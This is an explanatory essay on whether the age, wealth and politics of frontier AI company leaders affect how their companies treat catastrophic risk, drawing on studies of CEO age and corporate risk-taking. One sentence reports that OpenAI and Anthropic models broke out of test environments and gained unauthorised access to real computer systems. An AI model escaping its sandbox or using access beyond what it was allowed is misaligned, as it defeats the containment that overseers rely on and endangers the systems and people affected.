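# Do the age, wealth and politics of AI leaders shape how their companies treat risk?

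## The claim and what it would take to show it

A few companies train AI models that are among the most capable available. These frontier companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and, in China, DeepSeek. Their leaders are their chief executives and any founders who still hold real control, including Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Sundar Pichai at Google, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX. Many leaders are younger than a typical chief executive, several hold multibillion-dollar fortunes, and some spend heavily on politics. The leaders also have a large say in how fast their companies build models, how long they test them before release and how much they spend on making them safe.

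Musk, Altman and Amodei have all continued to build AI despite saying that it could be catastrophic. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports that Musk put the chance of human "annihilation" at 20%. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei has given odds of 10 to 25% that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes that estimate. It is part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of the industry. Amodei's estimate covers more than extinction risk, the probability that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people, though critics sometimes conflate the two.

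### The gamble and the rival explanations

People who blame AI leaders' circumstances for their companies' risk-taking can make a fairly strong case. They argue that a few people are gambling on behalf of everyone else, without their agreement. These leaders are young enough to expect decades of life in the world that AI would create, and rich enough to withstand most ordinary misfortunes. Winning would bring them a kind of power that money does not currently buy, and their political influence helps them resist rules that might restrain them. So they accept a danger that most people would refuse if given the choice.

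One part of the claim, that a few people are gambling for everyone, has many advocates. At a summit in New Delhi, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a dereliction of duty for governments to let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that the companies never asked the public whether it wanted the technology. The commentator Hightower (2026), in *Beware*, makes the popular version of the argument by asking who elected these billionaires to decide humanity's future. These objections could hold even if youth and wealth had no effect on the leaders, because a committee of sixty-year-old civil servants could also gamble with everyone's lives without asking.

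The evidence for the part about circumstances is weaker. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) In passing, they consider who would make the decision in practice, and suggest political leaders or the chief executives of frontier companies, whose public appearances and life histories suggest to them "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". This is an impression, not a finding from data, as they didn't survey chief executives or compare them with anyone else. They add that these people might feel forced into the gamble by geopolitical or competitive pressure, which is a different explanation from low aversion to risk.

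There are at least three ways to resist the claim. One is to argue that it has the direction wrong, because a forty-year-old billionaire has more years and more comforts to lose to extinction than a retired person of modest means. Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to raise this puzzle by pointing out that if everyone dies, the people building AI die too.

Their own explanation is mainly about beliefs, and they deny that "especially reckless people" run the AI companies. They argue that founders of new companies are usually too optimistic and that AI researchers have grown used to odds that would horrify a bridge engineer. The difference with AI, they say, is how bad failure would be. Torres blames ideology, in particular a hope of merging with machines and colonising space. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport also suspects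 ideology, in his case a Silicon Valley faith in salvation by technology, but he says this is a guess. If any of these writers is right, an older or poorer person with the same beliefs would act in much the same way.

Another possible explanation is competition. Musk has said of AI that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and Amodei has said that "if we don't build fast enough, then the authoritarian countries could win". A leader who thinks this way sees little good in stopping alone, whatever their age or wealth. These explanations can all be partly true of the same person, which is one reason the question is hard.

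### From a personal trait to a company's conduct

To change how much danger a company accepts, a leader's age, wealth or politics must first shape an attitude, such as a taste for risk. That attitude must then influence the leader's decisions, and those decisions must still affect what the company does after the board, investors, staff and competition have had their effect.

Researchers have evidence from other industries about parts of this chain. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial attitudes and corporate actions*, gave psychometric tests to senior executives. They found that chief executives were significantly more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the general population, and that these attitudes were associated with their companies' financial policies. This is evidence about the step from attitude to decision, but only for financial decisions, and a person who is comfortable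 with corporate debt can still be very afraid of pandemics.

On the last step, Cain and McKeon point out that a chief executive's preferences can affect a company's risk only through policies over which the chief executive has considerable influence. They therefore study takeovers, which chief executives dominate more than other corporate decisions. Chief executives may also dominate the decision to release a powerful AI model, or many departments may negotiate it, as they would a budget.

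Each added step between a leader's trait and company conduct also weakens the connection between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trait correlates at 0.3 with an attitude, the attitude at 0.3 with decisions, and decisions at 0.5 with company conduct. If the trait affects conduct only through this chain and the relationships are linear, its correlation with conduct is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.045. Even though every link in this example is real, the overall effect would be very hard to detect in a sample of a few companies.

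### One decision, different reasons

Suppose two leaders, Hale and Ortiz, each approve the same training run for a more powerful model. Hale thinks the chance that it leads to human extinction is one in a thousand, and would refuse at one in a hundred. Ortiz thinks the chance is one in ten and approves anyway, but an outsider would see the same decision from both.

Risk perception explains Hale's position. It is how likely and how bad someone believes a harm to be, regardless of their willingness to accept it. Ortiz might have an unusual risk preference, meaning a greater willingness to accept a given chance of loss for a given chance of gain. Or Ortiz might be no more willing to take risks than Hale, and just care less about the distant future. Time preference is how much less someone values an outcome because it comes later, and an executive who expects profits next year and disaster in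 2060 can give the disaster almost no weight. Ortiz might also care little about other people, and so weigh a vast personal gain against only one death, Ortiz's own.

Growiec and Prettner's model helps to pull these apart, because it has separate terms for the chance of catastrophe, for risk aversion and for impatience. They measure well-being as

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, θ (theta) is the degree of risk aversion, and death counts as zero. When θ equals 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. If θ is above 1, well-being can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. If θ is 1 or less, it has no ceiling.

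In a simplified example where everything happens at once, a world living at ten times subsistence faces a gamble that either kills everyone or makes everyone a thousand times richer. With θ at 2, well-being is 0.9 today and would be about 1 after a win, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of death is below about 10%. With θ at 1, well-being would rise from about 2.3 to 9.2, so the gamble is worth taking at any chance of death below 75%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates for ordinary individuals, and treat values of 1 or less as partly representing a world in which a few people with very low risk aversion decide. If their impression of chief executives is correct, the consequences are large. But nobody could tell a leader's θ from their behavior alone, because someone with θ at 2 who puts the chance of death at 5% would take the gamble, and so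 would someone with θ at 1 who puts it at 50%.

Growiec and Prettner represent impatience with a discount rate, which they vary between 0.2% and 5% a year. A benefit fifty years away keeps about 90% of its value at the lowest rate and about 8% at the highest. In their formula, the parameter θ governs both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk they will accept. They concede that the two do not obviously go together in real people.

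Concern for others matters because a leader stands to gain far more from the gamble than a stranger does, while both would lose their lives if it failed. If everyone stood to gain and lose equally, counting more people would multiply the gains and losses alike and would not change whether the gamble was worth taking.

Some testimony suggests that frontier companies do differ in this way. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In the thread announcing his departure, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that no one else would act responsibly, and so felt they had to get there first. This is one man's account,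 and it describes staff in general more than leaders. In a reply quoted by Newport, Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, added that the more senior the employee, "the more concerned they are". If he is right, low risk perception is a poor explanation of what Anthropic does.

A taste for risk does not follow either. Even a very risk-averse person could decide to go ahead if they thought a careless rival would otherwise build the same system, because they would be weighing one danger against another. Musk's remarks are harder still to classify. He has said that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", which could reflect a taste for risk, indifference to other people or resignation.

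A leader's reason for going ahead affects what might change the decision. Better evidence of danger might stop Hale, who already has a threshold, but not Ortiz. A leader who goes ahead only because of competitors might welcome an agreement that binds them too.

### What would count as evidence

A useful test would compare leaders who differ in age or wealth but run otherwise similar companies under similar pressure. Showing that AI leaders take more risks than the public would prove little, since Graham and colleagues found that of chief executives in general. Close matches are hard to find because there are only a handful of frontier companies, and they differ in almost everything.

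Researchers can also follow the same leader over time. In 2025, Amodei said he worried about building too slowly. In September 2026, he called for slowing the development of powerful models, according to an editor's note on Stoller (2026), *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. Between those two statements, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If Amodei did change his mind, plausible causes include new information and a new view of what rivals might agree to, but not being a year or so older.

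A change of leader looks like the cleanest test of a leader's influence, because the person changes while the company stays the same. It is cleaner still when the company did not choose the timing. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) studied a large panel of American companies and found no unusual swings in policy after chief executives left for reasons outside the company's control. It did find unusually large changes after other departures, and suggests that boards that want a new policy look for someone who will carry it out. If so, the new leader may well cause the change, but the board expected it and hired accordingly.

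The recent change at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the same problem. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes a flagship model months behind schedule and a string of senior departures. If the laboratory became more or less careful afterwards, the new leader, the delays and the new reporting line would all be possible causes.

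This difficulty is called selection. Companies choose leaders, or people choose jobs, to fit an existing attitude, so a trait and a policy go together without one causing the other. Selection is common. When Duke's Fuqua School of Business announced the study by Graham and colleagues, it said that companies seem to attract chief executives who reflect the company's "personality". In *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014) found that overconfident executives were more likely to be promoted to chief executive, and that mature, low-risk companies ready for a change of strategy tended to appoint them.

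In AI, selection for risk tolerance probably began before there were companies to run. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some people in 2015 already thought superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." They are partisans, and Musk complicates their claim because he co-founded OpenAI after warning loudly about AI. Still, the mechanism is plausible. A bold person might found an AI company at thirty, take big risks and become a billionaire because those risks worked out. That person would be young, rich and willing to take risks, but youth and wealth need not have caused the willingness.

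To deal with selection, economists look for circumstances that executives did not choose. Schoar and Zuo compared chief executives by the state of the economy when they entered the job market. Those who started in a recession later ran their companies more conservatively, with less debt and less spending on research and equipment. Executives don't control when recessions happen, so this is decent evidence that experience shapes their style, although a cautious company may still seek out a cautious executive. Roussanov and Savor, in *Status, Marriage, and Managers' Attitudes to Risk*, found that unmarried chief executives ran companies with more volatile share prices and more aggressive investment, and that these effects were weaker among older executives. To check whether marriage was just a marker of a cautious personality, they used differences in divorce law between American states. These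 laws affect who is married, and the method works if they are not connected to how companies invest in any other way.

Other researchers follow companies as they change leaders, or executives as they change employers. In *CEO Gender, Corporate Risk-Taking, and the Efficiency of Capital Allocation*, Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2016) found that corporate risk-taking fell when a woman succeeded a man as chief executive and rose in the reverse case. They reported that the result held after they adjusted for the matching of leaders to companies. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) tracked top managers across employers and found that individual managers helped to explain how strongly a company's shares moved with the whole market. By contrast, Fee and colleagues concluded in *Managers with and without Style* that managers do not carry a style between employers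 and that the standard statistical test for such styles is unsuitable. These last two studies measure different outcomes and could both be right, but their disagreement is a reason not to assume that leaders carry a fixed taste for risk from one company to the next.

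## How old the people building frontier AI are

The chief executives of the six best-known frontier companies are between 41 and 55. On average they are about twelve years younger than the chief executives of large listed American companies, but they are all older than the phrase "tech founder" suggests. Some founders of start-ups that build products on top of AI models can be in their twenties, and many of the researchers who train the models are also young. However, it is mostly the leaders who decide how much danger a frontier company accepts.

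### The leaders

| Company | Leader | Role | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | 41 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | 43 |
| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei | Co-founder, president and chair | about 39 |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive | 54 |
| Google | Larry Page | Co-founder with voting control | 53 |
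| Google | Sergey Brin | Co-founder with voting control | 53 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive | 42 |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Founder and chief executive | 55 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder and chief executive | about 41 |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Founder and chief executive | about 34 |

Dario Amodei's age comes from The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026), which takes it from CNN. The other ages are based on birth dates in standard biographies, which generally give only a birth year for Daniela Amodei, Liang and Yang, so their ages could be off by a year.

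Page and Brin belong in the table because together they hold most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, although Pichai manages it. Daniela Amodei belongs there because she, her brother and their five fellow founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters at Anthropic, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes all seven as millennials. That word usually means people born between 1981 and 1996, which would make the founders 30 to 45.

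Koray Kavukcuoglu and Alexandr Wang run large AI laboratories inside these companies, but they aren't leaders in the same sense because each has a boss who can overrule him. Kavukcuoglu, who now heads Google DeepMind, finished his doctorate around 2010, so he is probably in his forties. His predecessor, Demis Hassabis, is 50 and has become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports. Wang, who founded the data-labelling company Scale AI and now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, is 29. He is the clearest example of someone in their twenties with a very senior job at a frontier company, but he answers to Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes.

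Of Altman, Dario Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang, four are between 41 and 43, and the other two are 54 and 55. Their average age of 46 is therefore a little misleading.

### Compared with other companies

Executive-search firms usually put the average age of chief executives at large listed American companies in the high fifties. If 58 is about right, the AI leaders are twelve years younger. Part of that gap has little to do with AI, because five of the six AI chief executives are founders. A founder can run a company from its first day, while most large companies give the top job to someone who has spent decades working towards it. The sixth, Pichai, is now close to the usual age, but he was 43 when Google appointed him in 2015.

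It is fairer to compare founders with other founders, by their age when they started. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda, is the best-known work on this. It used American administrative records to find the ages of 2.7 million people who had founded companies that went on to hire at least one employee. The average founder was about 42 at the start. Among the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies, the average was 45, and a founder of 50 was almost twice as likely as a founder of 30 to reach that group.

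Most AI leaders were younger than the average founder when they began. Altman was 30 when he co-founded OpenAI, Zuckerberg was 19 when he co-founded Facebook, and Yang was about 30 when he started Moonshot. Dario Amodei and Liang were both about 38 when they started Anthropic and DeepSeek, only a few years below the average. Musk was 30 when he founded SpaceX but in his early fifties when he founded xAI.

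The study by Azoulay and colleagues is also a reason to be careful about famous cases such as Zuckerberg, who dropped out of college and built a giant company. It counted founders across the whole economy and found that success on this scale is more typical of middle age. The study measured growth, so it does not show whether younger founders run more dangerous companies.

### The founders in their twenties

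Much of the impression that the people leading AI are very young comes from start-ups. FutureSearch (2026), a company that sells AI research tools, lists 60 billionaires whose wealth comes mainly from AI and says this wealth skews "strikingly young". Michael Truell, who runs the company behind the coding tool Cursor, is 25, and all four of its co-founders became billionaires before turning 27. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere trains its own language models, became a billionaire at 29.

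This list is a poor guide to the age of the people in charge of frontier AI. It selects people by wealth, so it would include a 25-year-old whose start-up has soared in value but miss a 50-year-old engineer on a good salary. It also leaves out Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the 63-year-old chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the grounds that their wealth is incidental to AI. That rule is reasonable for counting AI fortunes, but Musk, who is 55, and Zuckerberg both lead frontier companies.

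Some new AI companies have older founders. The oldest billionaire on FutureSearch's list is Sanjay Ghemawat, who is about 60. He left Google in August 2026 after more than 25 years to start Discovery Loop with three former colleagues, including Jeff Dean, who is 58.

The founders of application start-ups also make different decisions from the leaders of frontier companies. A company like Cursor's maker decides how its product uses a model and what the product may do on a customer's computer. Those choices can matter for safety, but they don't include whether to train or release the world's most capable model. The distinction has been less clear since August 2026, when SpaceX bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares. Truell's company now belongs to a frontier company, but one run by Musk, who is thirty years older than Truell.

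### Researchers and other staff

Staff ages matter less here than leaders' ages, but they matter somewhat because employees can object to a decision or resign over it, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. There is little public information about the ages of staff at frontier companies.

Surveys of people who publish AI research are the usual substitute for data on the people building frontier AI. In a 2025 survey of AI authors, about 60% were aged 26 to 35, so the median author was in that range, and about 3% were over 55. That would make the median author at least six years younger than the youngest of the six chief executives, and about 20 to 30 years younger than Musk.

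Authors are an imperfect stand-in for company staff. Many are doctoral students at universities, which lowers their average age. Frontier companies keep much of their most valuable work secret, so the people who do it may publish little. Researchers are also only some of the staff, who include engineers, security specialists, lawyers and salespeople. The size of the resulting error is unclear. Companies hire many researchers straight from doctoral programmes, so their research teams could be nearly as young as the authors even if the rest of the staff are older.

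The samples are also small and spread thinly across the field. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. That is a respectable number for the field as a whole, but Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). The survey took place in May 2024, so it excludes anyone who has joined the field since.

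Payroll data avoid some of these problems because they cover employees whether or not they publish. Burleigh (2026), in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men*, reports figures from Pave, which makes software for managing pay. Between January 2023 and August 2025, the average age of employees rose from 34.3 to 39.4 at large public technology companies and from 35.1 to 36.6 at large private ones. The share aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% to 6.8% at the public companies and from 9.3% to 6.8% at the private ones.

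Ageing alone cannot explain the rise at public companies. If nobody had joined or left, the average age would have risen by about two and a half years, but it rose by about five. The rest must come from companies hiring fewer young people or losing more of them, or from a change in which companies Pave covers. At private companies the average rose by only a year and a half, so newcomers there were probably younger than the people they joined or replaced.

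These figures describe the technology industry in general. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, while Google and Meta were public, so even if each resembled other private or public technology companies, they would not all have changed in the same way. A fast-growing company can also keep its workforce young for years by hiring graduates.

Burleigh also describes a study by researchers at Harvard Business School and the French business school INSEAD that compared start-ups built around AI with other start-ups. The AI start-ups employed about 15% fewer entry-level workers, and their share of senior employees was about 20% higher. This is some evidence against the idea that AI companies are full of beginners. But senior employees aren't necessarily old, since a gifted researcher may reach a senior position at 28. The start-ups in the study were also much smaller than OpenAI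 or Anthropic.

Researchers could learn more from LinkedIn profiles by estimating people's ages from the year they finished their first degree. This would underestimate the ages of people who studied late, and it would miss some older workers who leave dates off their profiles because they fear discrimination. The most useful figures would have to come from the companies, and would separate the staff who train models from those who test them for danger and those who approve their release, because a company-wide average could hide a large difference between these groups.

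### Boards and gender

The people who formally supervise the leaders are often older. Directors of large American companies are typically in their early sixties, and some frontier companies have recruited people with long careers elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, to its board. *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* (Chowdhry, 2026) credits him with more than 30 years of leadership experience. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the 50-year-old chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chose him, so at least one of the more experienced directors was not chosen by the founders.

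Musk chairs SpaceX's board. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, identified nine directors before the company's stock market listing in June 2026, including Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, who is 63, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who is 59. Older directors might be more cautious than a younger chief executive, but their caution matters only if they can stop him, and Shotwell works for Musk.

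Shotwell is also the only woman among those nine directors. Daniela Amodei is the only woman in the table of leaders, and the only one among Anthropic's seven founders. Three of the 60 billionaires on FutureSearch's list are women: Amodei, Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab and Fei-Fei Li of World Labs. The Harvard and INSEAD researchers found that AI start-ups employ more men than comparable start-ups do.

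Gender could matter to risk, since Faccio and colleagues found that companies took fewer risks after a woman replaced a man as chief executive. But it does little to distinguish AI leaders from other chief executives, because about nine in ten chief executives of large American companies are also men. If six of them were picked at random, the chance that all would be men is about 53% (0.9⁶).

### What the claim of youth gets right

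Anthropic's chief executive is 43, which is unusually young for the head of a company that investors valued at $1.27 trillion on its first day of trading. Many AI researchers are probably young too. But the leaders who decide whether to release a frontier model are past their twenties and old enough to have run companies for years. Musk and Pichai are close in age to the heads of ordinary large companies.

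The age of AI leaders affects which evidence from other industries is relevant. Useful studies would compare chief executives in their mid-forties with those in their late fifties, to see whether the younger group takes noticeably more risks and whether the difference is large enough to show up in what their companies do. A study showing that 25-year-olds gamble more than 60-year-olds would be nearly useless here.

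Age is even less useful for explaining differences among the AI companies. Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Zuckerberg (Meta) and Liang (DeepSeek) were born within about two or three years of each other, so their ages almost certainly don't explain any differences in how their companies treat danger.

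## Whether younger executives take more risk

Younger chief executives tend to run companies that take more financial risk. But the difference is modest across the roughly twelve-year age gap between AI leaders and other chief executives. Youth itself probably accounts for only part of it, because boards choose leaders to suit their plans, and a manager with twenty years left to work has different incentives from one with five. All the research on executives in this section comes from companies outside frontier AI. The average American chief executive is 61, according to Axios' *American CEOs are getting older* (2026), so a "young" one in these studies is usually middle-aged.

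### Age and risk in the general population

The best evidence on ordinary people comes from surveys that question the same people year after year. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) uses two of them. In a Dutch survey that ran from 1993 to 2011, people rated six statements about money, such as whether they would borrow to make a promising investment. In a German survey with six rounds between 2004 and 2011, people rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In both countries, willingness to take risks fell steadily from early adulthood until about 65, and more slowly after that.

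Willingness to take risks fell by about 0.023 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ) with each year of age. A ten-year age difference mattered about half as much as being a man or a woman. The average AI chief executive is twelve years younger than the average head of a large American company, which would correspond to a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve at each age, a randomly chosen 46-year-old would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen 58-year-old about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if age made no difference.

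The effect of ageing is hard to separate from the effects of a person's generation and the year of the survey. A financial crisis, for example, might make everybody more cautious in a given year. Age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so no statistical method can estimate all three effects without a further assumption. Dohmen and colleagues assumed that attitudes change from year to year mainly because of the economy, and used economic growth in place of the survey year. When they also looked only at changes within the same individuals, they found a similar decline with age in Germany and a smaller one in the Netherlands.

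Older people might also give cautious answers because they see more danger, without being less willing to accept it. Dohmen and colleagues tested this with a German experiment in which people chose between lotteries with real money at stake. The odds were stated, so beliefs about danger should have mattered little, and the age pattern was much the same. The pattern also barely changed when they adjusted for how often people thought about the next one, five or ten years. The decline therefore seems to be mostly a change in risk preference.

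Willingness to take risks declines with age more in some countries than in others. *Propensity for Risk Taking* (Mata, Josef and Hertwig, 2016) compared how closely 147,118 people in 77 countries said they resembled someone who values adventure and taking risks. Older people gave more cautious answers in nearly all of these countries, and the decline was steep in the United States, Germany and China. In India it was only about a seventh as steep as in the United States. Nigeria and Pakistan had almost no decline, and Bahrain had none. The decline was generally less steep in countries with more poverty, violence and infant mortality, although it was also fairly slight in Japan. These exceptions suggest that biology is not the whole explanation, but they matter little for AI leaders because most frontier companies are American or Chinese.

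Another weakness of these surveys is that people may not behave as they say they would. Mata and colleagues acknowledge that only a few behavioural tasks show risk-taking declining with age. *Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) did find that average behaviour in its tasks changed with age in a similar way to people's descriptions of themselves. But the correlation between the two was small, so a person's survey answer only weakly predicted their behaviour in a task.

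Graham and colleagues found that chief executives are more tolerant of risk than the public. If boards reject timid candidates of every age, the gap in risk tolerance between young and old chief executives could be smaller than the gap between young and old people in general.

### What companies do under younger chief executives

*CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies* (Serfling, 2014), the most widely cited study of the subject, found that among listed American companies, those with older chief executives had share prices that fluctuated less. These companies also spent less on research and development, operated in more kinds of business and had lower fixed costs relative to their other costs, which makes profits steadier when sales fall. Risk was lowest when both the chief executive and the next most influential executive were older, and highest when both were younger.

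These are mainly comparisons between companies. Serfling reports that chief executives tend to work at companies whose risk preferences match their own, so selection could explain part of the pattern.

Yim (2013), in *The acquisitiveness of youth*, found a larger effect on takeovers. A company whose chief executive was 20 years older was about 30% less likely to announce one. If the effect is equally strong at every age, a 12-year difference would make a takeover about 19% less likely. Yim attributes this largely to pay rather than boldness. Chief executives usually get a large, permanent pay rise after a takeover, which is worth more to someone who will collect it for longer. A rise of $1 million a year adds up to $20 million for a 45-year-old who retires at 65, but $7 million for a 58-year-old.

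Two details support this explanation. The age effect was strongest where chief executives could expect or arrange high pay after a deal, and it was absent for other kinds of investment. If young executives simply liked risk, they would probably also take more of it in investments that didn't raise their pay.

Retirement has a similar effect on companies that are takeover targets. Jenter and Lewellen found that a company's chance of receiving a bid was close to 4% a year while its chief executive was under 65 and 6% once the chief executive had reached that age. The chance did not rise gradually before 65, and a change in appetite for risk would not explain such a sudden jump. The jump suggests that executives who were about to retire anyway had less reason to resist a sale.

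Li, Low and Makhija (2017), in *Career concerns and the busy life of the young CEO*, studied companies' moves into and out of lines of business. According to CBS News' *The Trouble with Younger CEOs*, which described an early version of the study, they compared chief executives under 50 with those over 60, using census data on 9,344 American companies between 1988 and 2005. About a quarter of the companies entered or left a line of business each year, and having a young chief executive raised the probability by 10 to 15%. If that increase is relative, the yearly chance rises from 25% to about 28%.

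The younger group also made larger changes and preferred buying existing operations to building new ones. This did not appear to make their companies less efficient, and in Li, Low and Makhija's 2011 working paper, younger chief executives' factories were more efficient. Some of the moves counted as bold here are fairly harmless. Closing a failing division, for example, can leave a company safer.

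### Who chooses a young chief executive

The evidence that hiring explains much of the pattern is strongest for innovation. In *Radical and Incremental Innovation*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik (2022) used American patents to identify companies whose inventions broke new ground, such as those with a few patents that later patents cited exceptionally often. Companies with younger chief executives were more innovative on every measure, but they had usually begun to produce more radical inventions before the younger person arrived. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that younger managers accounted for only about 1 to 7% of radical innovation in the economy. Serfling had found that younger chief executives spent more on research and development, but Acemoglu and colleagues did not.

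The way companies choose their leaders can also hide an effect of age. Kecht, Lizzeri and Saidi (2026), in *Aging at the Very Top*, found that the average age of American chief executives rose by ten years between 2000 and 2023, and they attribute the rise to demand for broad experience. When an industry became more uncertain, its companies appointed older chief executives, especially companies located a long journey from the offices of the big strategy consultancies, which can sell similar experience. If companies in uncertain industries tend to choose older leaders, a simple comparison of older and younger leaders would make the older ones look less cautious than they are.

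Combining many studies does not reveal a large effect of age. *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 308 studies and found that a chief executive's tenure, education, career experience and self-regard were all related to a company's strategic actions, but it did not list age among these traits. Wang's summary, *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Performance?*, gives the link between age and strategic actions as −0.01 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, "strategic actions" is a broad category, and opposite effects could cancel out. For example, an older chief executive might do fewer deals overall but more deals that spread the company's risks.

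A recent experiment avoids the problem of selection by giving different chief executives the same decision. Brenner's *Why do older CEOs invest less?* reports that, among more than 3,700 Danish chief executives, the older ones rated identical investment opportunities as less attractive. Neither greater risk aversion nor a shorter time horizon could readily explain this. The older executives seem to have needed more convincing that a project was good.

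If that applies to AI, a younger leader might approve a training run that an older one would refuse because the younger leader expects more from it, even if they are no more willing to accept danger. This is hard to reconcile with the lottery evidence, since the Germans became less willing to gamble as they aged even when they knew the odds. But business projects, including AI projects, don't come with stated odds, so the Danish result is probably more relevant.

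### Why a young manager might play safe

Economists also have a good argument for expecting younger managers to be more cautious. A manager of 40 has a short record, so one visible failure can badly damage their reputation for the next 25 years. A failure matters less to a manager of 60, who has a long record and may never need another job.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, 1990) showed how worries about reputation could lead managers to copy one another. In its model, able managers receive useful information about an investment and the rest receive noise, but nobody knows who is able. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because their information reflects the truth, so a manager who copies the others looks able. If the investment fails, observers blame bad luck that fooled everyone, whereas a manager who fails alone looks incompetent. Managers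 can therefore be rational to ignore their own good information and follow the crowd, particularly if their reputations are not yet secure.

However, imitating rivals is cautious only if the rivals are cautious. When every rival is racing to train a larger model, a manager protects their reputation by doing the same. A chief executive who paused alone and turned out to be wrong would look foolish, while one who joined the race could say that nobody saw the danger coming.

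In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole started from the same concern for reputation but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about age. In their model, able people learn quickly, so newcomers who want to look able overreact to new information. Later in their careers, they change too little, because changing course would mean admitting that their earlier decisions were mistaken.

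There is evidence for both accounts. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that younger fund managers were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results and held more conventional portfolios. *How Do CEOs Make Investment Decisions in Their Early Years of Tenure?* reports that chief executives more often invest too little in their first years in the job, especially if they are outsiders or interim appointees. Çolak and Korkeamäki, in *CEO mobility and corporate policy risk*, found riskier policies at companies whose chief executives could more easily move to another job, as you would expect if fear for their careers discourages executives from taking risks.

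Li and colleagues, however, found that young chief executives were bolder, and suggested that these executives were trying to signal confidence and superior ability. Fund managers and chief executives may differ because a fund's results are easy to compare with an index every quarter, while a chief executive who does nothing unusual for five years may be hard to distinguish from one with no ideas.

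### A founder whom nobody can easily dismiss

These career theories all assume that managers need to impress somebody, but a founder with voting control has much less need to. Such a founder has no reason to imitate others for fear of dismissal, so the argument that youth makes people cautious is much weaker. The argument that young managers act boldly to win their next job is also weaker, and so is Yim's, because a pay rise means little to someone with billions of dollars in shares. The founder's decisions would then depend mainly on their own taste for risk and their judgement of the project. Evidence from the general population suggests that a younger founder would be slightly bolder than an older one.

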